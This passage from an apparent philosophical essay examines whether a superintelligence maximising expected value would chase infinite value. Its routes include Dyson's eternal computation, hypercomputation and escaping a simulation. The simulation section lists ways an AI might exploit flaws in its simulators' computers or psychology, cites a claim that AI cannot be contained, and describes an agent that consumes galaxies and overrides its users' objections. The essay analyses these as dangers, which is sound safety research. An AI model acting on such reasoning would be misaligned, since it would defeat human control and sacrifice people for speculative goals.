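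Such an agent could never confirm that it had succeeded, because at every date the civilisation would have had only a finite amount of experience, with an infinite amount still to come. Sandberg and Manheim similarly argue that even in a favourable universe, resources become infinite only in the limit.

The scheme also needs hardware that lasts. Many theories predict that protons eventually decay, which would destroy all ordinary matter. Positronium, the material in Wilkinson's version of the choice, contains no protons, only an electron bound to its antiparticle, the positron. A computer made from it might keep working after ordinary matter was gone. But it would also have to get rid of heat, so the main objection to Dyson's scheme would still apply.

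### Why accelerating expansion blocks the scheme

Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy per unit volume of empty space. Krauss and Starkman show that a cosmological constant would defeat Dyson's scheme because it would fill space with faint radiation at a constant temperature. For the amount of energy that astronomers infer, that temperature is about 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero.

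A radiator cannot cool below the temperature of its surroundings without using energy. Once the civilisation reached that temperature, the energy needed for each thought could not fall below some fixed amount, so a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts. The civilisation couldn't run on the background radiation either, because cooling a body enough to absorb heat from the radiation would take more energy than the heat could supply.

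Acceleration also stops the civilisation from gathering fuel forever, because it carries distant galaxies out of reach. According to Sandberg and Manheim, even a traveller leaving Earth at the speed of light could never reach anything more than 14.5 billion light-years away. Krauss and Starkman estimate that in a little over two trillion years, everything beyond our local supercluster will be undetectable.

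They argue further that endless life would fail in any expanding universe. Their calculations suggest that no civilisation can collect infinite energy, even without a cosmological constant, because each machine's reach grows too slowly to make up for the thinning of matter. This alone doesn't refute Dyson, whose scheme needs only finite energy. Their other objections target the scheme directly:

- Hibernation needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy too, and over an infinite time it will eventually break while everyone is asleep.
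- A mind will receive only a finite number of photons from the cosmic background over all of future time. It therefore eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings, which it would need in order to compute without wasting energy.
- A finite civilisation has finite memory. To think new thoughts it must erase old ones, and erasing information produces heat.
- Each computation that gives off heat leaves the system in a lower energy state. Infinitely many such computations would need infinitely many states, which no finite system has.

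The last two objections do not rule out a future in which the same thoughts repeat forever. Krauss and Starkman do not think it sensible to call this life. An agent with aggregative values might still value it, because if a blissful hour is worth one unit, a second identical hour presumably adds another. Whether the scheme could produce infinite value would then depend partly on whether repeated experiences add to the total.

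*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson answered the argument from finite memory, and rescued the core of his scheme, by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, which store information in continuous quantities. He had earlier given the example of the angle between two stars, which could in principle record any number of digits in an expanding universe. But the same work, citing Dyson, accepts that the scheme fails if accelerated expansion continues. The temperature floor is therefore the most serious obstacle, and whether it exists depends on dark energy.

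Krauss and Starkman allow one possible exception to their argument. They suggest that a civilisation might create baby universes in which conscious life could appear, or move information into them, but they call this "vastly more speculative" than the rest of their discussion.

### Is dark energy weakening?

Dark energy is whatever drives the acceleration of the universe's expansion. Cosmologists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has a w of exactly −1. The acceleration can end only if the w of the universe's dominant component rises above −1/3, and Sandberg and Manheim note that it must stay there for settlement to continue indefinitely. In 2021 they cited a measured value of −0.98 ± 0.06 and said there was no evidence either way on whether w changes over time.

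An analysis of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, published in March 2025, favours a changing w. It came from the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. The strength of the result depends on which other measurements one adds, as figures in Volny's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* show. DESI's data alone differ from a cosmological constant by 2.3 sigma. Adding the cosmic microwave background raises this to 3.1 sigma, and adding supernovae gives between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

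Combining data can also create a false signal. Afroz and Mukherjee compared a supernova catalogue with DESI's measurements and found that the distances in the two datasets disagreed in a way that points to hidden errors, according to takoekino.pro's *Космологи усомнились в признаках меняющейся темной энергии*. When they allowed for the mismatch, the evidence that dark energy changes weakened and a cosmological constant fitted the data again. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a 2026 result has moved part of the evidence back towards a constant.

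Other cosmologists still think something is wrong with the standard picture. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says in *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) that she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory either. DESI has now mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and its team expects to publish the full analysis in 2027. The astrophysicist Kev Abazajian says in tportal's *Najveća 3D mapa svemira bi mogla slomiti modernu kozmologiju* that the signal is not yet strong enough and needs independent confirmation.

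Even a confirmed change in dark energy would be far from enough for Dyson's scheme. Dark energy could weaken but keep w below −1/3, and the acceleration would continue. It could also weaken for a few billion years and then settle at a new constant value. The scheme works only if dark energy stays weak forever, which astronomers can't confirm because they can only observe the past. Dyson's civilisation would also have to survive proton decay and the failure of its hibernation alarm clocks.

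If dark energy weakened enough for the universe's expansion to reverse, the universe would collapse in a Big Crunch, which Schilling describes as a remote possibility. Dyson calculated that life in a collapsing universe would need infinite energy for only a finite amount of experience. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) finds that life could not last forever under most models of dark energy.

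These results could affect which route to infinite value an agent that maximises expected value chooses, but not whether it pursues one. Stronger evidence that dark energy is fading would make Dyson's scheme more likely to work, compared with creating a universe, and the agent might store energy instead of building laboratories.

### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

A hypercomputer would take infinitely many steps in a finite time. If it spent one second on the first step, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on, it would finish within two seconds. Known physics is an obstacle, because quantum mechanics limits a system to about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule of energy, so ever faster steps need ever more energy. In the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, this energy comes from the collapse of the universe. As David Deutsch summarises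 it in *The Beginning and the End*, the universe is finite in space and time, but its memory, energy supply and number of computational steps are unlimited. Minds could then have infinite experience before the end, though there would be no time afterwards to check that they had. Tipler's theory needs a Big Crunch and Dyson's scheme needs endless expansion, so they cannot both work in the same universe. Sandberg and Manheim mention another possibility, in which faster-than-light travel lets a computer send information back in time, but they think the resulting paradoxes would cause more trouble for theories of value than a finite limit would.

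### The case for a ceiling on value

Sandberg and Manheim argue that value has an upper limit partly because the supply of reachable matter is finite. The decay of matter and black holes also limits how long anything can use that supply, and physics limits how much information a given region can hold. They put the information limit for the reachable universe at about 8.3 × 10^121 bits. A finite number of bits has a finite number of possible arrangements, so any ranking of them from worst to best has finitely many levels.

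They apply the same reasoning to people who consider one thing infinitely better than another, such as a human life compared with a banana. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 2 × 10^43 bananas. A life valued at one banana more than that would be worth more than all the bananas that could exist there, just as a life of infinite value would.

This substitution works when outcomes are certain but not for gambles. Someone who gives a life infinite value would prefer a 10^-50 chance of saving one to a guaranteed banana, while someone using the finite figure would take the banana. Sandberg and Manheim recognise that probabilities need a separate argument. For an agent with aggregative values, the limits on matter and time already provide most of the argument that value is finite, because they allow only finitely many lives of finite length.

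Despite these limits, an infinite future might still contain infinitely many Boltzmann brains, which are thinking brains that random fluctuations could occasionally assemble after the universe has run down. Sandberg and Manheim reply that nobody can affect what such brains experience, so the brains are largely irrelevant to decisions. They make an exception for an agent that could destroy space-time, for example by triggering the collapse of a false vacuum, and so prevent the brains from ever existing. Whether that would be good or bad depends on whether the brains' lives would be worth living.

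The obvious objection to this argument is that known physics may be wrong, as many successful theories have been. Sandberg and Manheim accept that they cannot refute this, but they give two reasons to doubt that it defeats their argument. New theories usually build on older ones, as Einstein's account of gravity built on Newton's. New theories have also tended to set stricter limits. Relativity allows fewer kinds of motion than classical mechanics, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can know or control at small scales. Future physics will probably differ from ours, but that doesn't mean it will permit infinite storage or energy. Sandberg and Manheim add that endless settlement would require current theories to be wrong about several independent things, including the future of the universe's expansion and the decay of matter.

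Sandberg and Manheim concede that any chance of error in their argument leads back to something like Pascal's wager, so they also question the decision rule. A common defence of maximising expected value is that gains and losses even out over many similar gambles, and another is that a trader can hedge one risk against another. Neither applies here, because the laws of physics are either as we think or not, and nobody can repeat or hedge the bet. This gives people a reason not to maximise expected value in such a case, but it would not stop a superintelligence already built to do so, unless the agent could revise its own decision rule.

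## Escaping a simulation or influencing a larger universe

The limits that block endless computation come from the physics of our universe. If our universe is a simulation, those limits may apply only inside it, and the computer running it may belong to a world with far more energy. A superintelligence looking for infinite value could then try to reach that world or influence it, without making a new universe or waiting for dark energy to fade.

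### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom's 2003 argument concerns "posthuman" civilisations, which would have enough computing power to simulate their own history, including conscious people. He argues that at least one of three claims is true: humanity is very likely to go extinct before reaching that stage, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. If the first two claims are false, simulated people with experiences like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated people with such experiences, and we cannot tell which group we belong to. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the third claim a "substantial probability" but declines to put a number on it.

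### Wei Dai's proposal

Bostrom's simulators presumably live in a universe much like ours, so reaching their world might only give the agent a second finite supply of resources. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai considers simulators in far richer universes. He assumes something like the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, which holds that every mathematical structure exists as a universe. Many universes, including some with much more computing power than ours, would then probably contain simulations of ours. A simulation might even be accidental, if a process in a very large universe happened to reproduce ours.

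The potential gain is the resources of these richer universes. Wei Dai offers the idea to total utilitarians who were not persuaded by his 2014 argument about trading influence between universes. In his proposal, the superintelligence first decides whether to search for such universes and, if so, uses some fraction of our universe's resources to do it. Since it cannot observe them, it must find them by reasoning and computation. It then works out which behaviour here would have the best expected effects there, and acts accordingly.

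Wei Dai lists four ways in which simulated beings might escape. They might exploit a flaw in the computer or its software, or a flaw in the psychology of the simulators. The simulators might also release them out of altruism, or for reasons of their own, such as wanting company. *Hacking the Simulation* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that a superintelligence should be able to help us escape from a simulation, because research on containing AI suggests that nobody can confine such a system in the long run. But that research concerns people trying to contain something more capable than themselves, whereas the simulators may be far more capable than anything they simulate.

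### Influence without escape

The agent might be able to influence a larger universe without escaping a simulation, or even being in one. Suppose a civilisation in a richer universe wants to know how superintelligences like this one behave, and will use its resources differently depending on the answer. If it can predict the agent's choice accurately, that choice determines the prediction and so affects what the civilisation does. Wei Dai points out that very intelligent beings may be able to reason about our decisions without simulating us step by step.

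His other example involves halting oracles, devices that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every program, but Tegmark's hypothesis implies that some universes contain such devices. Someone in one of those universes might ask an oracle about a program that models our universe and stops only if the superintelligence makes a certain decision. The oracle's answer would depend on that decision, even though nobody had run the program.

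This kind of influence doesn't require the agent to break out, but the agent still has to know who is making the prediction and how they will respond to it. The agent would never see the response, so it couldn't learn from its mistakes.

### Infinite, or only bigger?

Wei Dai imagines universes that can support an infinite amount of computation, or 3^^^3 human lifetimes. Although 3^^^3 is finite, it is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. An agent that maximises expected value would pursue a payoff that large even if the chance of success were one in 10^100, though a larger world of more ordinary size might not be worth the effort.

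An infinite larger world could also be less useful than a huge finite one. If it already contained infinitely many good lives, infinitarian paralysis would return unless the agent used hyperreal numbers, and even then adding finitely many lives would add only finite value. To produce infinite value, the agent would have to create or improve infinitely many lives, or one life that never ended. Controlling one computer in an infinite universe might not let it do either.

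Infinity also complicates the probabilities, because the fraction of people who are simulated is undefined in a universe with infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people. Bostrom suggests using a density instead. One draws a sphere around the computer at the bottom level of reality that ultimately runs our simulation, finds the fraction of observations inside it that are of the relevant kind, and sees what value this fraction approaches as the sphere grows.

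There may be no unsimulated universe for an agent to escape to. The physicist David Wolpert's *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) applies the theory of computation to the simulation hypothesis. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*, his framework raises the possibility of infinite chains of universes simulating one another, and perhaps of closed loops. In an endless chain, each escape would lead only to another simulation. A closed loop would also have no outermost universe.

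### Physical and logical arguments against a simulation

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates the energy and computing power that simulators would need if their physics were the same as ours. He considers three cases:

- **The visible universe in full detail.** Encoding it would take more energy than the visible universe contains.
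- **Earth in full detail.** Just starting the simulation would take as much energy as converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy, and every further time step would take roughly as much again.
- **Earth in low detail.** The simulation has to be fine enough to reproduce the high-energy neutrinos that physicists have detected passing through the planet. Encoding it would take only about as much energy as the sun radiates in two minutes. But even a black hole used as a computer would take absurdly long to calculate one second of Earth's history.

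Bostrom replies that simulators would not need to calculate any of this. They would only need to make the world look real to the people inside. They could fill in details when someone looks, and correct mistakes by editing memories or rerunning the simulation from an earlier point. Edge and Brown (2026) responded to Vazza with a commentary in the same journal. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay about their response, argues that Vazza's paper does not address Bostrom's basic premise.

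This criticism is strongest against Vazza's first case, since Bostrom never claimed that anyone simulates the whole universe down to the smallest scale. Vazza's low-detail Earth is closer to Bostrom's idea. Vazza argues that many people can share a consistent world only if the simulation contains a consistent model of it, and that this model takes a great deal of computation once those people do physics experiments. But he concedes in a footnote that simulators could keep astronomers busy with fake data using a modest amount of computation, and he does not explain why they couldn't also fake the readings of a neutrino detector.

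Whoever is right, the calculation does not rule out Wei Dai's proposal, because the simulators' universe may have different physics. Vazza tested this possibility by randomly varying six physical constants, each over 20 orders of magnitude. He found many combinations that would let someone simulate a low-detail Earth quickly enough and with a reasonable amount of power, but he did not examine whether life could exist in such universes. He says that universes with entirely different laws cannot be tested.

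*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". The argument starts from the fact that there are mathematical truths no algorithm can establish. The paper proposes that a complete theory of physics would have one part that algorithms can follow and another made up of truths they cannot establish. It concludes that a computer could reproduce only the first part, and so could never reproduce our universe.

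*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) objects that this confuses what anyone can prove about a universe with what the universe does. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, illustrates the difference. No algorithm can answer every question about what its patterns will eventually do, yet an ordinary computer can run it one step at a time. To rule out a simulation, one would have to show that getting from one state of nature to the next requires solving an undecidable problem. Nobody has found a physical process that requires this.

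Even if someone did find one, the argument would exclude only simulators whose computers are no more powerful in principle than ours. It would not exclude simulators in a universe with halting oracles. Because Wei Dai's proposal allows such a wide range of possible universes, it is very hard to refute, but the agent also has little basis for estimating its chances.

### What could count as evidence

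Simulators could reveal that the agent's world is simulated by announcing themselves or by bringing someone into their world. Without their help, the agent would have to look for physical evidence. Physicists have suggested checking whether the most energetic cosmic rays show traces of an underlying grid. Bostrom doubts that superintelligent simulators would use such a crude way of simulating space, and thinks they could fake the results of any test that people can now carry out. A superintelligence might be harder to fool, but it could still conclude little from finding no evidence.

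Some discoveries would be ambiguous evidence about whether we live in a simulation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) discusses a quantum system that Ringel and Kovrizhin showed is exponentially hard to simulate on ordinary computers, which one could take as evidence against a simulation. Bostrom answers that simulators could use quantum computers or fake the system's behaviour. The review also considers whether certain black holes in our universe allow hypercomputation. If they do, this would either count against a simulation or suggest that the simulators have even more powerful computers than we thought.

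The agent's own success would be indirect evidence that it is in a simulation. Bostrom says that if our civilisation came close to technological maturity with no clear danger ahead, his first claim would become less likely and the other two more likely. A superintelligence about to settle other stars would be in that position. If it also planned to simulate its own history, it would have some reason to doubt the second claim as well.

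Even if the agent became fairly confident that it was in a simulation, it would not learn from any of this how rich the simulators' universe is or whether anything there is worth reaching. Vazza compares our situation to that of conscious characters in the video game Pac-Man, who could never infer from their own world that ours has gravity or a third dimension.

### The risk of a shutdown

Trying to leave might cause the simulators to end the simulation. Bostrom describes an argument by the philosopher Preston Greene about simulators who want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop. If the people inside found experimental evidence of the simulation, their history would no longer resemble an unsimulated one, so the simulation would lose its value and the simulators might switch it off.

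Bostrom agrees that people should probably not carry out a conclusive test even if they could devise one. He compares trying to hack the simulation to smashing two rocks together to cause a nuclear explosion, which is foolish if it cannot work and more foolish if it can. But he thinks purely philosophical reasoning does not raise Greene's concern, because unsimulated civilisations would reason the same way. Much of the search Wei Dai describes should be safe for this reason. Exploiting a flaw in the simulators' computer would not be safe, because an unsimulated civilisation has no such flaw to exploit.

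The search might also use too much computing power. Bostrom suggests that simulators could stop a simulated civilisation from using excessive amounts, or end it soon after it started. Turning galaxies into computers would be an obvious trigger. Simulators with infinite computing power would not need to limit its use, so this risk is lower in the worlds where infinite value might be attainable.

The loss of 10^52 lives in a shutdown would not by itself deter an agent using the extended decision rule. The agent would hold back only if a shutdown lowered its overall chance of infinite good, for example by ruling out a better attempt later. That concern might lead it to prepare more carefully or try philosophical methods first, but not to give up.

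A superintelligent agent might also cooperate with more powerful beings instead of exploiting them. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", and that we may have moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that respects them. If simulators are part of such a host, the agent might influence them more safely by behaving well than by trying to break out.

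### Tomasik's model

The simulation argument also affects plans that don't involve escape. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, points out that simulating a whole interstellar civilisation would take an enormous amount of computing power. Most simulations of planets at our stage therefore probably stop before the civilisation can expand, so long-term plans made inside them fail. Helping people or animals in the near term still works if the simulation includes them and lasts a few decades.

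He compares the two kinds of plan using five quantities:

- **E** is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two.
- **N** is the average amount that an expanding civilisation's computers will produce.
- **F** is the fraction of N that goes into simulating planets whose civilisations are about to expand.
- **T** is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, because future minds may feel more intensely and be easier to help.
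- **D** is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future reliably.

For every E units of experience on a real planet, there are N × F units on simulated ones. The probability of being on a real planet is therefore E / (E + N × F). A long-term plan is worth N × T × D on a real planet and nothing on a simulated one, while near-term help is worth E on either. Dividing the expected value of the long-term plan, L, by that of near-term help, S, gives

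L/S = (T × D) / (E/N + F).

Tomasik thinks E/N may be below 10^-30. If it is 10^-30 and there are no simulations, his estimates of 10^4 for T and 10^-3 for D make the long-term plan 10^31 times as valuable as near-term help. His estimate of 10^-6 for F lowers the chance of being on a real planet to about 10^-24 and reduces that ratio to 10^7. He stresses that these inputs are very uncertain and that other plausible values could favour near-term help.

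Making the future larger does not restore the original advantage, because it also adds proportionally more simulated planets. However large N becomes, the ratio stays below T × D / F. Tomasik restricts his model to a finite number of civilisations, so it does not settle what happens when the prize is infinite. But it does show that assuming the same small probability of winning as the prize grows can be a mistake, since a larger prize may make the agent less likely to be in a position to win it.

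The argument holds even if simulations are unlikely to be common. If the chance that they are common is only one per cent, the ratio rises to roughly 10^9, still far below 10^31. The argument does assume that an agent should think of itself as choosing for all its copies at once. An agent that counted itself as only one copy could object that it might be on a real planet, where only a long-term plan has an enormous effect. Tomasik answers that near-term help also has an enormous effect, because all the copies make the same choice and each helps someone.

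He also considers a base universe with unlimited computing power, where simulators could let simulations run to the end. Even then, he thinks there might be millions of short simulations for every long one. If the simulators ran every possible history of our universe in full, the civilisations inside would probably run their own simulations, and most copies of us would be in those, so the argument would still apply.

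He accepts one exception, which is that F could be extremely small if civilisations had so much computing power that a tiny fraction would cover every simulation of early planets they could want. He guesses that F would still not fall below about 10^-15 or 10^-20, because a few civilisations would value such simulations for their own sake. If F were 10^-20, the long-term plan would be 10^21 times as valuable as near-term help.

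The possibility that the superintelligence is in a short-lived simulation counts against creating universes and storing energy for the distant future. A laboratory in the simulation would create a new universe only if the simulators' computer calculated one, and stored energy would vanish when the simulation ended. Wei Dai's route could still work in a simulation, and might even depend on being in one.

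But Tomasik is also sceptical that simulated people could have a massive impact by helping their simulators. Simulators who wanted to learn about the universe would do better to build an AI than to simulate primates, and the information from one simulation among a great many would add little. The simulators' values might also be opposed to ours. A simulated superintelligence would be a more useful researcher than a primate, but it would face the other two problems.

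### Pascal's mugging and philosophical mistakes

Wei Dai isn't sure about the objection that his proposal is a form of Pascal's mugging. He says that once someone works out why we should not pay the mugger, the same reasons may apply to leaving a simulation, though he doesn't think this very likely because the two cases are not that similar. He recommends only that we put ourselves in a position to find out what we should do, not that we do the equivalent of paying.

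This is a reasonable answer for people today, who can improve their understanding without giving up much. It does not help a superintelligence that has finished its research and must decide whether to commit the resources. If the research puts the chance of success at one in 10^100, the superintelligence faces the original problem again.

He worries more that a philosophical mistake could waste the whole opportunity. We might never realise that our actions can affect larger universes, or we might miscalculate the expected value of trying. We might not know how to value the strange processes and beings we found there, or we might choose the wrong way to influence them. He sees no way for experience to correct these errors, so he wants AI systems whose philosophical ability keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can help correct their users' mistakes instead of merely deferring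 to them.

An agent could also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a richer universe depends on its decisions. It could then use up whole galaxies trying to influence that universe and never discover the error. If it had been built not to defer to its users on philosophical questions, it might do this even if they objected.

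## When infinite hypotheses compete

The routes to infinite value can conflict. Tipler's requires the universe to collapse, while Dyson's requires it to expand forever, and an attempt to break out of a simulation could end every other project inside it. Any of the routes might also lead to infinite harm. An agent that puts infinite value first has to weigh all these possibilities when it chooses what to do. Its rule may give no answer, or one that even a tiny change in its beliefs would reverse.

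### Do the possibilities cancel out?

For every story in which sacrificing a galaxy leads to infinite good, someone can invent another in which the same sacrifice leads to infinite bad. If the agent has no evidence for one over the other, it might treat them as equally likely. Under the extended decision rule, the agent would then choose based on finite value and build habitats.

Bostrom replies that this works only if the probabilities match exactly. An agent's credences depend on how simple each hypothesis seems, loose analogies with past experience, what authorities have said, and hunches. He thinks it would be almost miraculous if these influences balanced perfectly.

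Suppose the agent thinks that creating universes has a 10^-20 chance of producing infinite good but not infinite bad, and an equal chance of the reverse. The difference is zero, so the rule favours building the habitats. The agent then notices a slight reason to raise the first chance by one part in ten billion. The difference is now 10^-30, and the rule requires the agent to give up 10^52 good lives to create universes. If the reason had favoured the second chance instead, the rule would have required the agent to avoid creating universes, however much finite good it had to give up. It might then have used the same galaxies to stop anyone else from creating them.

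The possibility of infinitely bad outcomes therefore gives the agent a second thing to be fanatical about, rather than restraining it as an ordinary risk would. A superintelligence that constantly revised its credences could switch from creating universes to preventing them whenever the remainder left after cancellation changed sign. Bostrom adds that the appeal to cancellation may backfire, because a huge sacrifice is even harder to defend when only a hunch supports it.

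### Universes full of suffering

Creating universes in a laboratory could produce infinite good and infinite bad together. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that creating them would be very bad. Inflation that never ends produces infinitely many universes, and random quantum processes set their starting conditions. If a random universe has a fixed, nonzero chance of containing suffering, infinitely many of them will contain it. Infinitely many would repeat the Holocaust, and infinitely many would be as close to hell as physics allows.

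The same reasoning guarantees infinitely many happy lives. Tomasik's case against creating universes rests partly on moral principles that don't add happiness and suffering together. One is that creating a life of suffering is worse than failing to create a happy one. Another is that the happiness of some people cannot justify the torture of others. An agent with purely aggregative values accepts neither principle, so it needs to know whether a typical universe contains more good than bad.

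Physics doesn't settle the question, and people disagree about whether to try creating laboratory universes. When Tomasik polled about 100 people online, 37 were in favour and 62 were against. He quotes the physicist Eduardo Guendelman, who compares the decision to having children while knowing that their lives will include both pain and joy.

The extended decision rule gives no credit for a world with both infinite good and infinite bad, so creating random universes could spoil a better route. Suppose an agent in an otherwise finite world found a way to keep a happy civilisation thinking forever. The world would then contain infinite good and only finite bad. If the agent also created endless random universes, the world would contain infinite bad as well, and the agent's earlier success would no longer count.

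The reverse case is worse. If the agent expected its world to contain infinite suffering and only finite happiness, it could improve its score by creating random universes, which would add infinite happiness along with more infinite suffering. The rule would then move the outcome from the worst category to the neutral one, even though the agent had helped none of the original victims.

### When the world is already infinite

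Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if it contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones, each of at least some fixed size. He argued in 2011 that ours is probably like this. If space is flat or open and has the simplest overall shape, it contains infinitely many planets. Each has some chance of producing intelligent life, so there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones.

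The total value of a world with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones is undefined. Suppose every good life is worth +1 and every bad one −1. Adding them in groups of two good lives and one bad gives 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which grows without limit. Adding them in groups of one good life and two bad gives −1 − 1 − 1 and so on, which falls without limit. Both methods eventually include every life.

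Infinitarian paralysis usually concerns finite acts, such as saving one life, but it also undermines the case for creating universes. Under the ordinary arithmetic of infinities, adding one infinite quantity to another of the same kind does not increase the total. If the world already holds infinite good and infinite bad, neither a single habitat nor a new chain of universes changes the total.

The physics of universe creation makes the agent more likely to be in this situation. Inflation would let a few kilograms grow into a universe, but many versions of it also produce universes naturally. Reducing Suffering quotes Guth's remark that natural inflation multiplies universes on time scales as short as 10^-37 seconds, so a laboratory has no apparent chance of competing. Guth adds that a universe made in a laboratory would start its own endless chain of universes.

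The attempt therefore matters to an agent using the extended decision rule only if someone can start inflation deliberately and the world does not already contain infinitely many universes. Both conditions holding is less likely than universe creation being possible, but it isn't impossible, so paralysis weakens the case for the laboratory without removing it.

Some people doubt that counting universes makes sense. Tomasik quotes Carl Shulman, who argues that if there are infinitely many universes anyway, an agent can affect only their measure, roughly the share of reality that each kind of universe makes up. On some accounts, creating new universes would leave this share unchanged. In Tomasik's first picture of the problem, reality is like an endless checkerboard, and adding squares gives the same board. In his second, it is like an endless row of bubbles, one above each whole number. Adding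 a second bubble above every multiple of 25 seems to increase the number of bubbles, although mathematicians would count both collections as the same size. His intuition favours the second picture, but he would change his mind if only the measure turned out to be real.

### Comparing infinite worlds by their differences

The agent could try to avoid undefined totals by comparing worlds place by place. Bostrom examines several rules of this kind, which the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed. In the simplest useful version, one world is better than another if, once the comparison covers enough places, it stays ahead however many more are added. Here are two worlds, with numbers for the value at each place:

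- World 1: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and so on
- World 2: 1, 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on

World 2 has more value at the second place, but World 1 has more total value across any finite set of places that includes the second and at least two others. World 1 is therefore better, even though both worlds have infinite total value.

This rule restores the value of ordinary good deeds. If the places are regions of space, filling some of them with happy people improves those regions and leaves the rest unchanged. So the 10^52 lives count again, whether or not the wider universe is infinite.

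Created universes are harder to handle because they add places that exist in one world and not in the other. The basic rules require both worlds to have the same places, and the strongest version covers only some of the cases where they differ. If the agent counted missing places as zero, creating universes that were all good would be an improvement. But if half were worth +1 and half −1, the result could depend on the order in which the agent added them up, as it did with the lives.

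Within our universe, the stronger rules avoid this problem by following the natural order of space and time, but universes that have separated from ours have no obvious place in that order. Bostrom also objects to using the order at all. He imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms, in which two in every three guests are happy. The guests can swap rooms so that only one in three rooms has a happy guest, without anyone leaving, arriving or feeling any different. A rule that follows the room numbers implies that the swap made the world worse. Classical utilitarians cannot accept this, since nobody is worse off.

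Another problem, which matters more to an agent that gambles, is that these rules rank worlds without measuring how much better one is than another. Suppose one act guarantees a fairly good infinite world, while another might lead to a better or worse one. To choose between them, the agent must know how likely the better world has to be to justify the risk, and a ranking doesn't contain this information. Ord's hyperreal values do contain it, but they also need an order for the running totals.

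The agent could instead count only the changes that its own acts cause. Under known physics these changes are finite, so the calculation seems to work. But Bostrom points out that any positive chance of affecting infinitely many places makes the expected change undefined, and a superintelligence looking for routes to infinite value is searching for such a chance.

### Assumptions that steady the rule

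Bostrom suggests that the extended decision rule might still lead to sensible choices if one infinite possibility were much more likely than the rest. He calls such a belief an empirical stabilising assumption. In one of his examples, humanity is the only intelligent species in a finite universe, and God will reward everyone with eternal life if people collectively behave well enough. Anyone who believed this was by far the most likely route to infinite value would have reason to follow traditional morality and encourage others to do so.

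In his other example, our descendants use new physics to create infinitely many people. Even if this is unlikely, it favours survival and ordinary decency, as long as these offer a better chance of infinite good than other courses of action.

The rule would also give research a very high priority, since even slightly better knowledge of infinite prospects could be enormously valuable. Bostrom has in mind cosmology, philosophy, theology and the study of the future. He doesn't think everyone would have to abandon other work for these subjects, because a richer, fairer and better-educated society might also help people eventually understand them. He concludes that accepting the rule may not have very radical practical effects.

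This is less reassuring for a superintelligence that already controlled the reachable resources, because it might not need a thriving human society to discover new physics. It would keep people alive and happy only if doing so gave a better chance of infinite good than using their resources in some other way. That might be the case, for example if people could help it notice its own mistakes, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

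The advice to do research is easier to defend. The agent would have good reason to compare the routes before using resources it could not recover, and for a while this might look like caution. But the rule sets no limit on the resources it should use for research. If turning another galaxy into computers improved its chances of achieving infinite value at all, the good lives that galaxy could have supported would not count against doing so.

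We also cannot be sure that survival leads to good outcomes. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argues that human values may not shape an expansion into space from Earth, and that even if they do, the expansion will more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. Happiness could increase even more than suffering, so survival could still be good overall. But the stabilising assumption needs a separate argument that our descendants would use infinite power well. In his story, Bostrom simply assumes that decent behaviour now makes this more likely.

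Another proposal relies on the idea that an infinite universe probably contains infinitely many exact copies of any agent, all facing the same choice. Bostrom considers evaluating their acts together, as though they were one act. Saving a drowning child would then be linked to saving infinitely many drowning children, and would raise the average well-being per region of space. This link is much stronger than the link between anything people do today and some future technology, so the infinite prospect tied to ordinary acts would outweigh the speculative one.

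The proposal could support building habitats. If the agent were 50 per cent confident that it had infinitely many copies, building them would offer a 50 per cent chance of infinite good, compared with one in 10^100 for the new universe. But Bostrom warns that this advantage disappears if some infinite values are greater than others. Each copy's habitats would hold a finite number of lives, while each copy's laboratory might produce infinitely many. An agent using hyperreal numbers could then prefer the laboratory again.

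### The St Petersburg gamble

The difficulties so far involve infinite outcomes, but similar ones arise when every possible outcome is finite. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 good lives if heads comes up on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, doubling each time. The chances of these prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each prize adds 1 good life to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite.

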